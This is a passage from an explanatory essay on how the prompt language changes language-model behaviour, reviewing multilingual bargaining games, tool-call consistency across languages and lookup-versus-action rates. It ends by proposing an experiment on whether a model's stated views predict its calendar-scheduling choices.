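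Like the choices in the studies of principles, dilemmas and everyday actions, these are hypothetical. A model that picks "save the boy" is still answering a question. Bargaining is a little closer to conduct, because each move changes what happens next. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four older models play 4,320 games against one another in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one game, a player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. The average opening offer was 43.3 in English and 38.0 in Punjabi. Players accepted 93% of proposals in English, 87% in Punjabi and 84% in Gujarati.

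Lower offers could reflect a different idea of fairness, but the study has no figures for how Punjabi speakers play. The final payoffs didn't differ significantly from those in English. The prompts for the Indian languages told the model to "speak and bargain only in" that language, and the English games had no such instruction, so the models may have been playing a character.

Two experiments from August 2026 tested models with tools. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, gave eight models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and compared the sequences of tool calls. Models vary even when they repeat a task in one language, so the researchers calculated

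retention = agreement between languages / agreement within one language

With the temperature at zero, four larger models retained 71–73% of their usual pattern when the language changed. Even unrelated sequences agree more than half the time by chance, and correcting for this divides the figure by about five. Much of the difference arose because the models routed tasks in other languages through English, often with an extra call to a translation tool. The researchers recorded the tool calls without carrying them out, and the tasks, such as reading comprehension, didn't involve a conflict between values.

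*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 used a larger share of their tool calls to look things up, and a smaller share to change anything, when working in languages other than English. This could be caution, or it could equally be that the models were less sure what the instructions meant and had to check more before acting.

So language affects what models do as well as what they say, but these experiments don't test whether what they say predicts what they do. To test this, researchers could give a model control of a calendar in which clients' requests clash with family events, using the same clashes in English and German. In separate conversations, they would ask whether it agrees that work should come first. Suppose the model agreed in 60% of the English conversations and 30% of the German ones. If its stated position guided its choices, it should also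 move more family events in English. The researchers would have to check that it understood the requests equally well in both languages, and that its own answers predicted its scheduling better than another model's answers did.
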